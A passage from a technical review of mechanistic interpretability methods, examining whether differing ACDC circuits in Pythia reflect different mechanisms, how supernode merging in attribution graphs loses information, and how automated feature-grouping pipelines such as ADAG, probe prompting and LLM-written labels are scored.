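If two circuits differ, the model may have two mechanisms, or the search may have found two descriptions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the words in a task without changing the task. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The task requires the same copying whatever the words are, but models often do worse with rare ones.

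The team sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. A fifth set mixed all four bands in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using three independent sets of prompts for each condition. The runs produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours.

The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, those for the rarest words had 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words, and only 15% of all the edges that ACDC ever selected appeared in every condition. But running ACDC again on the same band changed the circuits almost as much as switching bands did:

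| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The more important test is in the last two columns. Circuits found with one kind of word worked nearly as well on the others, even though the circuits shared fewer than half their edges in the three largest models. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

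The largest model was an exception to the average results. Its circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, but those found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The team attributes this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. The circuit sizes are consistent with this explanation, and the pattern mostly reversed on a second task, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger. Still, a circuit found with common words leaves out something the model uses for rarer ones, even if it's only extra support for the same mechanism.

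When the team patched every edge except those found in all five conditions, the largest model's accuracy was only about 12%. Keeping the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges shared by all five conditions involved most of the attention heads known to carry out copying and, in the largest model, all 25 heads with the expected attention pattern.

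A further test is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The team added each band's "specific" edges to the fully shared ones. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. The team defines specific edges as those found in only one condition, and reports elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. But in all five models, the improvement in this test equals the entire gap between the shared edges and the complete circuit. The team probably added every edge in the circuit that wasn't fully shared. If so, the test confirms that whole circuits transfer between bands, but it doesn't show what edges unique to one band do.

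They also swapped the model's internal state at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, as it did when the prompts came from the same band. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. Two different mechanisms could produce this result if they stored their answers in the same form.

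### Would the test have noticed two mechanisms?

To check that the test could report more than one mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task that calls for two. The first token is a cue either to copy from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs had the opposite effect.

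In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use largely separate parts of a small network. It might miss mechanisms that share most of their components, which seems more likely in a large model.

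The results were similar on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are". Circuits from different bands transferred well in all five models. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band, and it was about two percentage points.

The edges in this study connect whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and ACDC keeps or removes each edge at every position at once. Two kinds of word could activate different features inside the same MLP block, or use the same edge at different positions, and still produce identical-looking circuits. The results therefore don't establish that two attribution graphs with different features describe the same mechanism. One sign that rare words are processed differently is that, in all five models, the prediction settled in later layers for rare words than for common ones. The team couldn't explain why.

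### Testing the boxes or the arrows

Results like these depend on how strictly researchers test a circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their original values, and all the others carry values from the corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, if any of a component's outgoing edges is selected, all of them carry their original values. For example, if a circuit includes one of an attention head's 40 outgoing edges, edge-level evaluation restores only that edge, while source-level evaluation restores all 40.

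Makou and colleagues scored the edges shared by all five conditions at both edge level and source level. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. Source-level evaluation therefore makes an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It has much less room to inflate the score of a complete circuit that already reaches 88% at edge level.

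The same distinction applies to attribution graphs. Suppressing or amplifying a feature changes all of its effects on the rest of the model, including those along edges that pruning removed. Parekh's patching test and the steering with the hand-made Dallas diagram therefore left the arrows largely untested. To test one arrow, an experimenter has to block one feature's effect on another without changing the first feature's other effects.

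### What an edge can support

If an edge appears under both strict and loose settings, its presence doesn't depend on a convenient choice of threshold. It could still depend on the transcoder, and the model might give the same answer without it through another route. Only an intervention in the original model can rule out these two possibilities.

A missing edge is much weaker evidence. In an attribution graph, the researcher can look up the weight the edge had before pruning. A weight near zero means that the replacement model has almost no direct connection there, while a weight just below the cut-off means only that other edges were stronger. ACDC doesn't offer this check, because whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed. If two edges do the same job, removing the first makes the second necessary, and the final circuit contains only the second.

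For the same reason, a difference between two diagrams doesn't by itself show that the model uses two mechanisms. Researchers first need to know how much a diagram changes when they repeat the procedure under the same conditions. They can then test whether the parts found on one prompt also control the answer on the other.

Claims about groups of parts are probably safer than claims about individual edges. Makou and colleagues' circuits varied a lot from run to run, but the copying heads kept appearing. In an attribution graph, one threshold might keep six features that promote words starting with D and another only four, but both diagrams would still have a box for that role. The box's reliability then depends on how someone decided which features belong in it.

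## Merging features into supernodes and what the merger loses

Even a heavily pruned graph usually contains several features that seem to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues think a single feature often makes up only part of one component of the mechanism, so they merge related features into supernodes to show the whole component. They acknowledge that this "likely loses information". Whether the loss matters depends partly on why the graph contains near-duplicate features.

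### Where the duplicates come from

Some narrow features come from how researchers train transcoders. The sparsity penalty grows with the number of active features, so one narrow feature for saying "during" in a passage about history can add less to the penalty than a general "during" feature plus a separate one for history. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it probably explains why no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during".

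The LessWrong post *do sparse autoencoders find true features* describes the extreme case in which features split as far as they can. This would satisfy the training objective, but it would take exponentially many features and discard all the structure in the data. The post still argues that too much splitting is better than too little, because researchers can trace circuits through the smaller features. That is reasonable as long as someone can recombine those features.

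Splitting can also leave gaps in a general feature, because narrower features take over some of the cases it should cover. This is called feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A supernode for US cities would also need the features for those two cities.

Amplification is another source, as in the chain of seven Copenhagen features. In a per-layer graph, someone has to merge such chains by hand.

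Transcoders can also break up a continuous structure. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain many "lookup table" features, each for a different combination of inputs. Merging these features into one supernode would make the graph smaller but wouldn't recover the helix.

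The features merged into a supernode may not always be duplicates. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for "-ent" itself. Lindsey and colleagues can't yet tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rule. Merging these features into one supernode labelled "rhymes with bent" undoes the split if there is only one rule, but hides how the model finds the rhyme if there are several.

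### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges in the graph. They choose among these criteria based on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

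The three "Digital" features can be merged into one supernode in the acronym prompt, where only the initial D matters. They might need to stay separate on another prompt, such as one where the model has to copy the word exactly as written, because the answer would then depend on whether the word was "digital" or "Digital".

A researcher therefore needs some idea of the mechanism before grouping features, which makes circular reasoning easy. Someone who expects the model to build an acronym letter by letter will group features by letter, and the finished diagram will then have one path per letter. The paper doesn't measure how coherent its groups are. Readers have to judge this by inspecting the features in each box, which they can do in the interactive diagrams but not in a printed figure.

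The boxes also don't show how many features they contain. In the acronym diagram, the box for saying a word that starts with D has six features and the box for putting an A in second place has one, but the two look like equal parts of the mechanism.

### What an arrow between boxes measures

After grouping the features, researchers have to replace many edges between features with one arrow between boxes. Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average. For a source box S and a target box T, the formula is

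edge(S→T) = Σₜ [ext(t) × Σₛ A′(s→t)] / Σₜ ext(t)

where *t* runs over the features in T and *s* over the features in S. A′(s→t) is the share of *t*'s input that comes directly from *s*, as in the normalised matrix behind the influence scores. The weight ext(t), which the paper writes as frac_external, is the share of *t*'s input that comes from outside T.

Suppose T contains two features. Feature t1 gets all its input from outside the box, 0.9 of it from S and 0.1 from elsewhere. Feature t2 gets 0.9 of its input from t1 and only 0.1 from outside, all of it from S. The plain average of the two shares from S is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. The formula gives

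(1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91 / 1.1 ≈ 0.83

The higher figure better describes where the box gets its information, because t2 mostly repeats t1. The difference is larger in a long chain. If the first of seven Copenhagen features gets all its input from the word "Copenhagen", and each of the others gets all its input from the one before, the formula gives 1, while the plain average is 1/7, or about 0.14. A reader who saw only the average would think that the word hardly mattered.

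Even so, 0.83 is a little low. The outside shares of t1 and t2 total 1.1, and S supplies 1.0 of that, or 91%. The formula gives less because it counts t2's small outside share twice, once as the weight and once in the share from S. The missing part is an arrow from T to itself, with a weight of about 0.08, which a diagram would normally leave out.

More seriously, the formula ignores how much each feature influences the answer. Suppose a box contains two features. One gets all its input from S and has an influence of 0.5, and the other gets all its input from another box, R, and has an influence of 0.01. The arrows from S and R will both have a weight of 0.5, although about 98% of the influence belongs to the feature that depends on S. Multiplying each feature's weight by its influence would fix this.

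### When members pull in opposite directions

Suppose a supernode contains two features that change an output's score by +4 and −3. Adding these effects gives the supernode an edge of +1, which looks weak even though suppressing the first feature alone lowers the score by 4 and suppressing the second alone raises it by 3.

Ignoring the signs instead overstates the box's influence, as it can for a single feature. If the absolute values of all inputs to the output add up to 10, the box's share is 0.7, although suppressing the whole box would change the score by only 1.

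Requiring all the features in a box to push in the same direction prevents cancellation, but someone has to check those directions, because features that respond to the same words can have opposite effects. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often happened among neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper tested three standard clustering methods on questions like the Dallas one. Depending on the method and the number of groups, between 10% and 23% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every candidate answer compared. The paper's own method, which requires both inputs and effects to be similar, reduced this to 0.1% or less. These figures don't include pairs that disagree on only some of the answers, so cancellation for a particular answer is probably more common.

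### A test for safe merging

Causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model can stand in for a more detailed one, offers a stricter test than matching signs. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the abstract invariance condition, under which two detailed states can share one value in the simple model only if they have the same downstream effects. For a supernode, this means an intervention must have the same effect however it is spread over the features inside.

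Total cholesterol fails this test because it is the sum of HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it. The effect of a ten-point increase in the total therefore depends on which kind increases.

For the direct effects in an attribution graph, the condition reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose a box contains two features with activities a₁ and a₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ to a later node. That node receives

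w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

If the value of the box is the total activity, a₁ + a₂, the merger is exact only when the two weights are equal. When the first weight is twice the second, 2a₁ + a₂ works instead, but only if the same ratio holds for every later node outside the box. Weights of 0.4 and 0.2 to one node and 0.6 and 0.3 to another meet this condition. If the weights to the second node were 0.3 and 0.6, no single number for the box would predict the input to both nodes.

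The three "Digital" features have positive edges to the same later nodes, which is a weaker property. It ensures that the merged arrow has the right sign, but the size of the effect can still depend on which feature changes. Comparing edges can also mislead because an edge is activity times weight, so two features can have equal edges on one prompt but very different weights.

Few groups of real features are likely to pass the test exactly, so it is more useful to measure how badly they fail. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) defines an abstraction error that does this. It compares two calculations, one that makes a change in the detailed model and then summarises the result, and one that summarises the change first and then runs the simple model. The error is the largest disagreement between them over all choices of cause and effect, and it is zero for a perfect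 abstraction.

The same comparison works for the two features with effects of +4 and −3. Suppose each has an activity of 1, and the box's value is their total activity, 2. The box's edge of +1 then implies an effect of 0.5 per unit of activity.

| Intervention | Change predicted from the box | Actual change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress both features | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Double both features | +1 | +1 | 0 |
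| Suppress only the +4 feature | −0.5 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Suppress only the −3 feature | −0.5 | +3 | 3.5 |

Scaling all the features in a supernode together can confirm the diagram even when the grouping is flawed. Researchers usually validate supernodes this way, which weakens the evidence for them. Changing the features one at a time, or in random halves, would test the grouping better.

### When the test fails

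Simplified models are often useful even when they fail the invariance condition, and Xia and Bareinboim propose a way to keep them consistent. Their projected abstractions treat an intervention on a merged variable as a distribution over the detailed interventions it could stand for, so the detail lost in the merger is represented as randomness.

Their running example has two cheap insurance plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other, so the effect of "a cheap plan" is ambiguous. One company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one. If the proportions stay the same, its cheap plans have a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Another company sells them in the reverse proportions, so its success rate is 26%. Both figures are correct, but calculating either requires knowing the mix.

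The mix of features in a supernode would have to come from how their activities vary across prompts, which a single attribution graph doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues note that different prompts can activate different subsets of the same category of features, which makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises. For example, two graphs could both have a supernode for saying "during" but share no features.

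An average can also hide the problem again. Suppressing one of the two opposing features at random changes the score by −0.5 on average, although the actual change is always either −4 or +3. Xia and Bareinboim tested their method on images, and adapting it to language model features would take considerable work. It would be easier to print the range of individual effects next to each arrow. A label such as "+1, from −3 to +4" would immediately show readers that the merged features have opposing effects.

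### Paths and loops that the model doesn't have

Merging can also create a path between nodes that aren't connected in the detailed graph. One common rule, which Schooltink and Zennaro call Cluster DAG, draws an arrow between two groups if any member of one affects any member of the other. They motivate merging with the example of an ecologist who combines all subspecies of deer into a single population. Suppose that wolves hunt only red deer, only fallow deer eat the berry bushes, and the two kinds of deer don't affect each other. The merged diagram has a path from wolves through deer to bushes, so a reader might conclude that more wolves would mean more berries, even though the detailed model has no such path.

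The same can happen in a supernode if one feature receives the input and another produces the effect. The weighted formula doesn't prevent this because it calculates each arrow separately. Choosing features that promote each other helps because a signal that enters through one feature can then leave through another.

When one feature in a supernode promotes another, the effect of an intervention depends on which feature is suppressed. Suppose t1 adds 1 to the output directly, t2 adds 3, and t2 gets all its input from t1. The supernode's edge to the output is then 4. Suppressing t1 removes the full 4, because t2 loses its input, while suppressing t2 removes only 3. The diagram doesn't show this difference because merging the features hides the connection from t1 to t2.

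Feedback between boxes causes more trouble. Xia and Bareinboim only allow groupings in which no effect leaves a group and later returns to it. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", putting all the Copenhagen features in one box and all the Denmark features in another breaks this rule. The diagram then has arrows in both directions between the two boxes, although nothing in the model runs backwards.

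Splitting both boxes by layer would restore the order but bring back much of the long chain that the merger was supposed to remove. Putting everything in one box would remove the loop but also the step from the city to the country, the most interesting part of the computation. For this prompt, two boxes with a note about the loop are probably the best compromise.

### Labels broader than the features

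A supernode's label describes what its features have in common on one prompt, but each feature may also do other things. In Ameisen and colleagues' diagram of how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one supernode contains features for the name Michael, for Michael Jordan and for other celebrities. They deliberately included another feature that is more strongly active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", because it shares the facet that matters for this prompt. This grouping is fine for explaining the answer, but the supernode's features do not necessarily represent Michael Jordan wherever they are active.

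Labels can also be wrong for the prompt being analysed. In their study of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, the team first labelled a feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They had relied on examples of text where the feature was active, and what came next in those examples fitted both descriptions.

Merging this feature with the true "ends in 5" features would remove a necessary step. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, so any feature that reads the two numbers directly must satisfy

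input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

If a feature adds up a separate contribution from each digit and activates when the total passes a threshold, then a feature active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can recognise every sum of 5 in one step. The model needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, which then activate the features for the sum. Merging all of these into a single box labelled "sum ends in 5" would make it look as if the model went straight from the digits to their sum.

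The team could catch this mistake because they could chart each feature's activity over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Features involved in refusing a request have no equivalent chart. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" combine features that do specialised jobs at different depths of the model. Automating the grouping and labelling doesn't necessarily help. When Patel and colleagues had a language model do both for arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

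## Automatic grouping and how it has been scored

Grouping features by hand is slow, and two people may sort the same graph differently. Three recent pipelines automate the job, using different criteria for similarity. ADAG, from Arora and colleagues, compares what activates each feature and how it affects the output. Probe prompting compares features' activity across a set of related prompts. Patel and colleagues have a language model describe each feature in a few words and then sort the descriptions. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a supernode, so each team chose its own tests, which tend to favour that team's method.

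### Comparing causes and effects

Features are usually labelled using their top text examples and the tokens they directly promote. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence misses long-range effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In the earliest layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

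ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt. The first shows how much of the neuron's activity came from each input token. The second shows how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the likeliest output tokens. The grouping then takes four steps:

1. For each prompt, compare two neurons' input lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Do the same for their output lists.
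2. Set negative similarities to zero and combine the two numbers, *a* and *b*, with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b).
3. Average the result over all prompts where both neurons survive pruning. Pairs that never appear together get zero.
4. Divide the neurons into *k* groups with spectral clustering, which uses the pattern of similarities to place strongly linked neurons close together before splitting them up. A person chooses *k*.

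The harmonic mean is low unless both similarities are high. If two neurons respond to the same words (0.9) but have nearly unrelated effects (0.1), the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. If their effects are opposite, the harmonic mean is zero.

ADAG groups neurons once for a whole set of prompts, so a researcher can follow the same group across prompts. But it can't directly match features that do the same job on different prompts, like the various features for saying "during" that Ameisen and colleagues found in Haiku. These may never be active together, in which case ADAG can group them only if other features link them.

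### How much the algorithm matters

Arora and colleagues compared several versions of this method, along with standard clustering algorithms, on questions about state capitals. They used three measures.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each feature, let *a* be its average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is

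(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all features. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, it is 0.6. A score near zero means that the groups run into each other, and a negative score means that features tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

Size variation is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by the average size. It is zero when all groups are the same size. With 16 groups, its maximum is √15, or about 3.87, which it reaches when one group contains everything.

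The third measure is the share of pairs within a group that have opposite effects on every output token compared. The table shows results for six of the nine methods.

| Method | Size variation, 16 groups | Silhouette, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ADAG with an ordinary mean | 0.25 | −0.10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
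| ADAG without normalisation | 1.91 | 0.09 | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| K-means | 2.97 | −0.06 | 14.4% | 10.3% |
| Ward | 3.28 | −0.08 | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Standard spectral clustering | 3.81 | −0.17 | 20.2% | 22.5% |

The last three methods join each neuron's input and output lists into one long list and cluster those. Standard spectral clustering had a size variation of 3.81, which is possible only if one of its 16 groups has at least about 97% of the neurons. Its 20.2% of opposing pairs is therefore roughly what you would get by putting the whole circuit in one group. K-means and Ward also put most of the neurons in a single group.

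Small technical choices also affect the groups. One is normalisation, which adjusts for how strongly each neuron is linked to all the others. Without it, the same similarity scores produced 11.7% opposing pairs at 64 groups instead of almost none. Many boxes in the finished diagram would then contain neurons working against each other, but a reader couldn't tell from the diagram whether normalisation had been used.

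ADAG is clearly best at keeping opposing neurons apart, which is what the harmonic mean was meant to do. The evidence that its groups are natural units is much weaker. Its silhouette score is only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so the groups have no clear boundaries. Another version scored 0.27 with 64 groups, but its groups were less even in size and it had 5.2% opposing pairs. It isn't obvious that groups should be similar in size, since the boxes in hand-made diagrams such as the acronym one vary in size.

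### When a label predicts the wrong effect

ADAG labels each group by having one language model write candidate descriptions and another predict the group's profile from each. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true profiles, and ADAG keeps the description with the highest score. On eight hand-made groups, the model's descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, and an expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of a group's effects on the output, the model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. However, the model's figures are for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score, while the expert presumably made one attempt at each description.

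A high score doesn't guarantee that the label predicts the effect of changing the group. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt from an impatient user who has five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. The team traced more than 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and steered each group on the original prompt.

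Without steering, 28% of the answers gave harmful advice. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as its label suggests. But switching off one labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, even though its label and its higher activity on the variants that got safer answers both implied an increase. Perhaps the model needs these neurons to give any direct answer. Arora and colleagues suggest something similar for another group, which seems to be involved in following instructions generally.

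### Comparing behaviour on related prompts

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) groups features by how they respond when the prompt changes. Birardi revised the study with Paulo in 2026.

The method first keeps the most influential features in a graph. A language model then picks out concepts in the original prompt and writes a short probe sentence about each. For "The company that makes the iPhone was founded by", the probes include "A famous product is the iPhone" and "A major technology company is Apple". The method records each feature's activity on every token of every probe, then applies fixed rules to these records to assign the feature one of four roles.

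| Role | Main rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | At least 80% of its peaks are on the same word | A feature active on "iPhone" and almost nothing else |
| Concept | It peaks reliably on several related words | A feature active on "Hopper", "painter" and parts of "Nighthawks" |
| Relationship | Its activity is spread across the sentence | A feature active on "capital", "Delaware", "Wilmington" and "state" |
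| Say X | At least half its peaks are on words like "is", and it is in layer 7 or later | A feature active on "is" just before the answer |

To measure how spread out the activity is, Birardi subtracts the average activity from the peak and divides by the peak. A feature with an activity of 10 on one of five words and zero on the others has an average of 2, so it scores (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. A feature with activities of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 4 scores (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. Birardi classifies a feature as a relationship feature if its typical score across the probes is below 0.45.

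Each feature then gets a name, and features with the same name form a supernode. A dictionary feature is named after the word where its activation peaks. To name a Say X feature, the pipeline finds the nearest content word within seven tokens, searching forwards from "is" and backwards from "of". If a feature fits several roles, the pipeline uses a weighted score to choose between them. Features that don't behave consistently on at least 60% of the probes stay ungrouped.

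With fixed rules, anyone can check why a feature ended up in a box, but the rules can also fail in predictable ways. Names are single tokens, so a feature that seems to detect Rhode Island is called "Island". On a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the English probes and word lists produced no valid groups. Adding French probes and a list of French function words fixed most of the problem.

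The 2026 revision tested the rules on about 8,000 features from prompts about US states, books, products and paintings. Moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so few features are close to a cut-off. This stability doesn't mean there are really four roles, and three statistical methods for choosing the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13.

The revision also sorted the features into four clusters with k-means instead of the rules. Agreement between the clusters and the roles was 0.51 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. It ranged from 0.24 for paintings to 0.60 for products. Some agreement is expected because the clusters and the rules use the same measurements. Birardi and Paulo reasonably describe the four roles as a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

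Birardi's original version compared the rules with two simpler methods on the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. One clustered features by similarity of activity, and the other by layer and influence.

| Measure | Rules | Similar activity | Layer and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that peak on their group's usual token | 42.5% | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Similarity of activity within groups | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
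| Silhouette score | 0.12 | −0.39 | 0.71 |

The rules do best on the first measure, but they form groups using peak tokens, which that measure also uses. Clustering by layer has a much higher silhouette score, probably because that score is higher when grouped features are close together in much the same quantities that the clustering uses. Neither result shows which groups best explain the model's answer.

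The replacement score can't resolve this either. It was 0.49 for all three methods because they kept the same features and only grouped them differently. Even shuffling the features among the boxes at random wouldn't change it.

### Sorting written descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried the simplest approach they could think of. GPT-5 mini reads five text examples for each feature, along with the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most, and writes a short description. It then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

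1. It reads the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features and dropping groups that seem irrelevant.

In each pass, the model also receives the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents, which is still far less than paying a researcher for an hour or two.

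The team compared the results with hand-made groups for 15 prompts on Gemma-2-2B, using two tests. In both, a language model first writes a description of a group from its members' descriptions. In feature detection, a model is given that description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. In text detection, it is instead given ten pieces of text and has to pick the five that activated features in the group. Guessing would score 10% on feature detection and 50% on text detection.

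| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features, no third pass | 250.1 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
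| Random groups | – | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The full pipeline put over five times as many features in each group as people did, yet scored much higher on feature detection. Group size doesn't explain the whole difference, since the pipeline also did better with only the top 50 features. But feature detection favours the pipeline because the test uses the same kind of short descriptions that the pipeline sorted. People may also group features by their connections or their role in the prompt, which the descriptions may not include.

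On text detection, which uses the underlying text examples, people and the pipeline scored nearly the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, people scored 72.0% and the pipeline scored 70.9%. The results support the team's claim that the pipeline's groups are about as easy to interpret as hand-made ones. They don't show that the pipeline's groups are better, or that they explain the model's answer equally well.

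### Why coarse groups score well

In both tests, the wrong options come from features that the pipeline left ungrouped. Suppose a graph has one group for Texas and another for Oklahoma, and a third pass merges them into "southern states". The test shows the judge one of these features alongside nine ungrouped ones, perhaps about punctuation or music. The label "southern states" helps the judge pick the right feature as well as "Texas" would. The judge never has to tell a Texas feature from an Oklahoma one, although that distinction matters if the answer is Austin.

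This could also explain why feature detection rises from 81.9% with the top 200 features to 93.4% with all of them. With only 200 features, the pipeline leaves many relevant ones ungrouped, and these can appear as plausible wrong options. With all of them, it groups most of the relevant ones, so the wrong options are mainly features it rejected as unrelated to the prompt. Patel and colleagues don't test this explanation. Text detection barely rises, but it has little room to, since descriptions of single features score only 85.4%.

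Taking the wrong options from other groups would make the test harder, but it still wouldn't penalise merging the Texas and Oklahoma features, because once they are in one group, the test can't use one as the wrong option for the other. A better test would check whether the group's label predicts what each member does, for example by suppressing the features one at a time.

Addition is an example of how little one can learn about mechanism from these scores. Earlier work found that language models add numbers along two paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 groups it produced. Only 12 names described an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% referred to tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% described saying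 a number. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, feature detection was still 87%.

The team conclude that the tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything important. That seems right, because a box labelled "plus sign" can contain only features that respond to plus signs and still not help the reader understand how the model adds.

### Instructions that decide what the diagram can show

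The pipeline's instructions contain many decisions about what a good diagram should look like. For example, group names can't exceed five words. Features that promote a concept must stay separate from features that represent it, so "say Texas" and "Texas" can't share a box. This is sensible because the two usually belong to different steps.

The ban on grammatical groups keeps diagrams from filling up with boxes for prepositions and punctuation, but it is more questionable because grammar is sometimes the behaviour under study. The instructions give "say 'is'" as an example of a group that is never valid, yet one of the 15 test prompts, "The girl that the teacher sees", has "is" as its answer. Two other prompts test whether the model says "are" after a plural subject. The general instructions allow rare exceptions when the prompt or output is about grammar, but the first-pass instructions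 allow none. The paper's eight side-by-side comparisons with hand-made diagrams cover sports, seasons, currencies and languages, so they don't show what happened on the grammar prompts.

The same rule could have hidden part of the mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen studied in Qwen-3, where the model outputs "an" because it is about to write "accountant". A diagram from this pipeline might have a box for "accountant", but it would probably omit the features that promote articles, so the reader would not see how the plan leads to "an".

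The pipeline also does not use each feature's layer, position in the prompt or edges. Features with the same description can therefore share a box even if they are many layers apart, which can create false loops like the one between Copenhagen and Denmark. Features with the same description on two different words can also share a box, even if only one of them affects the answer. Patel and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and point out that people often work backwards from the output, using the surrounding features to decide what each one does.

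These instructions also make it harder to compare neurons with transcoder features. On questions about capitals, the pipeline grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest this is because many neurons don't represent a clean concept. But they gave the pipeline about 148 neurons per graph and only 45 transcoder features, so more of the neurons may have been minor. Under these instructions, the pipeline would also leave out a neuron with a clear grammatical role.

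### A survey of a thousand prompts

Cheap annotation lets researchers look for interesting mechanisms without knowing in advance where they are. Patel and colleagues collected 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia where Gemma-2-2B's top guess was correct but its confidence was no higher than 80%. They excluded passages where the next word was a function word such as "the". At 5 cents a graph, annotating them all would cost about $50. Doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

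GPT-5.4 then rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including whether it contained hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers or an unexpected mechanism. The team used the ratings to choose ten graphs, reviewed them, and found two interesting.

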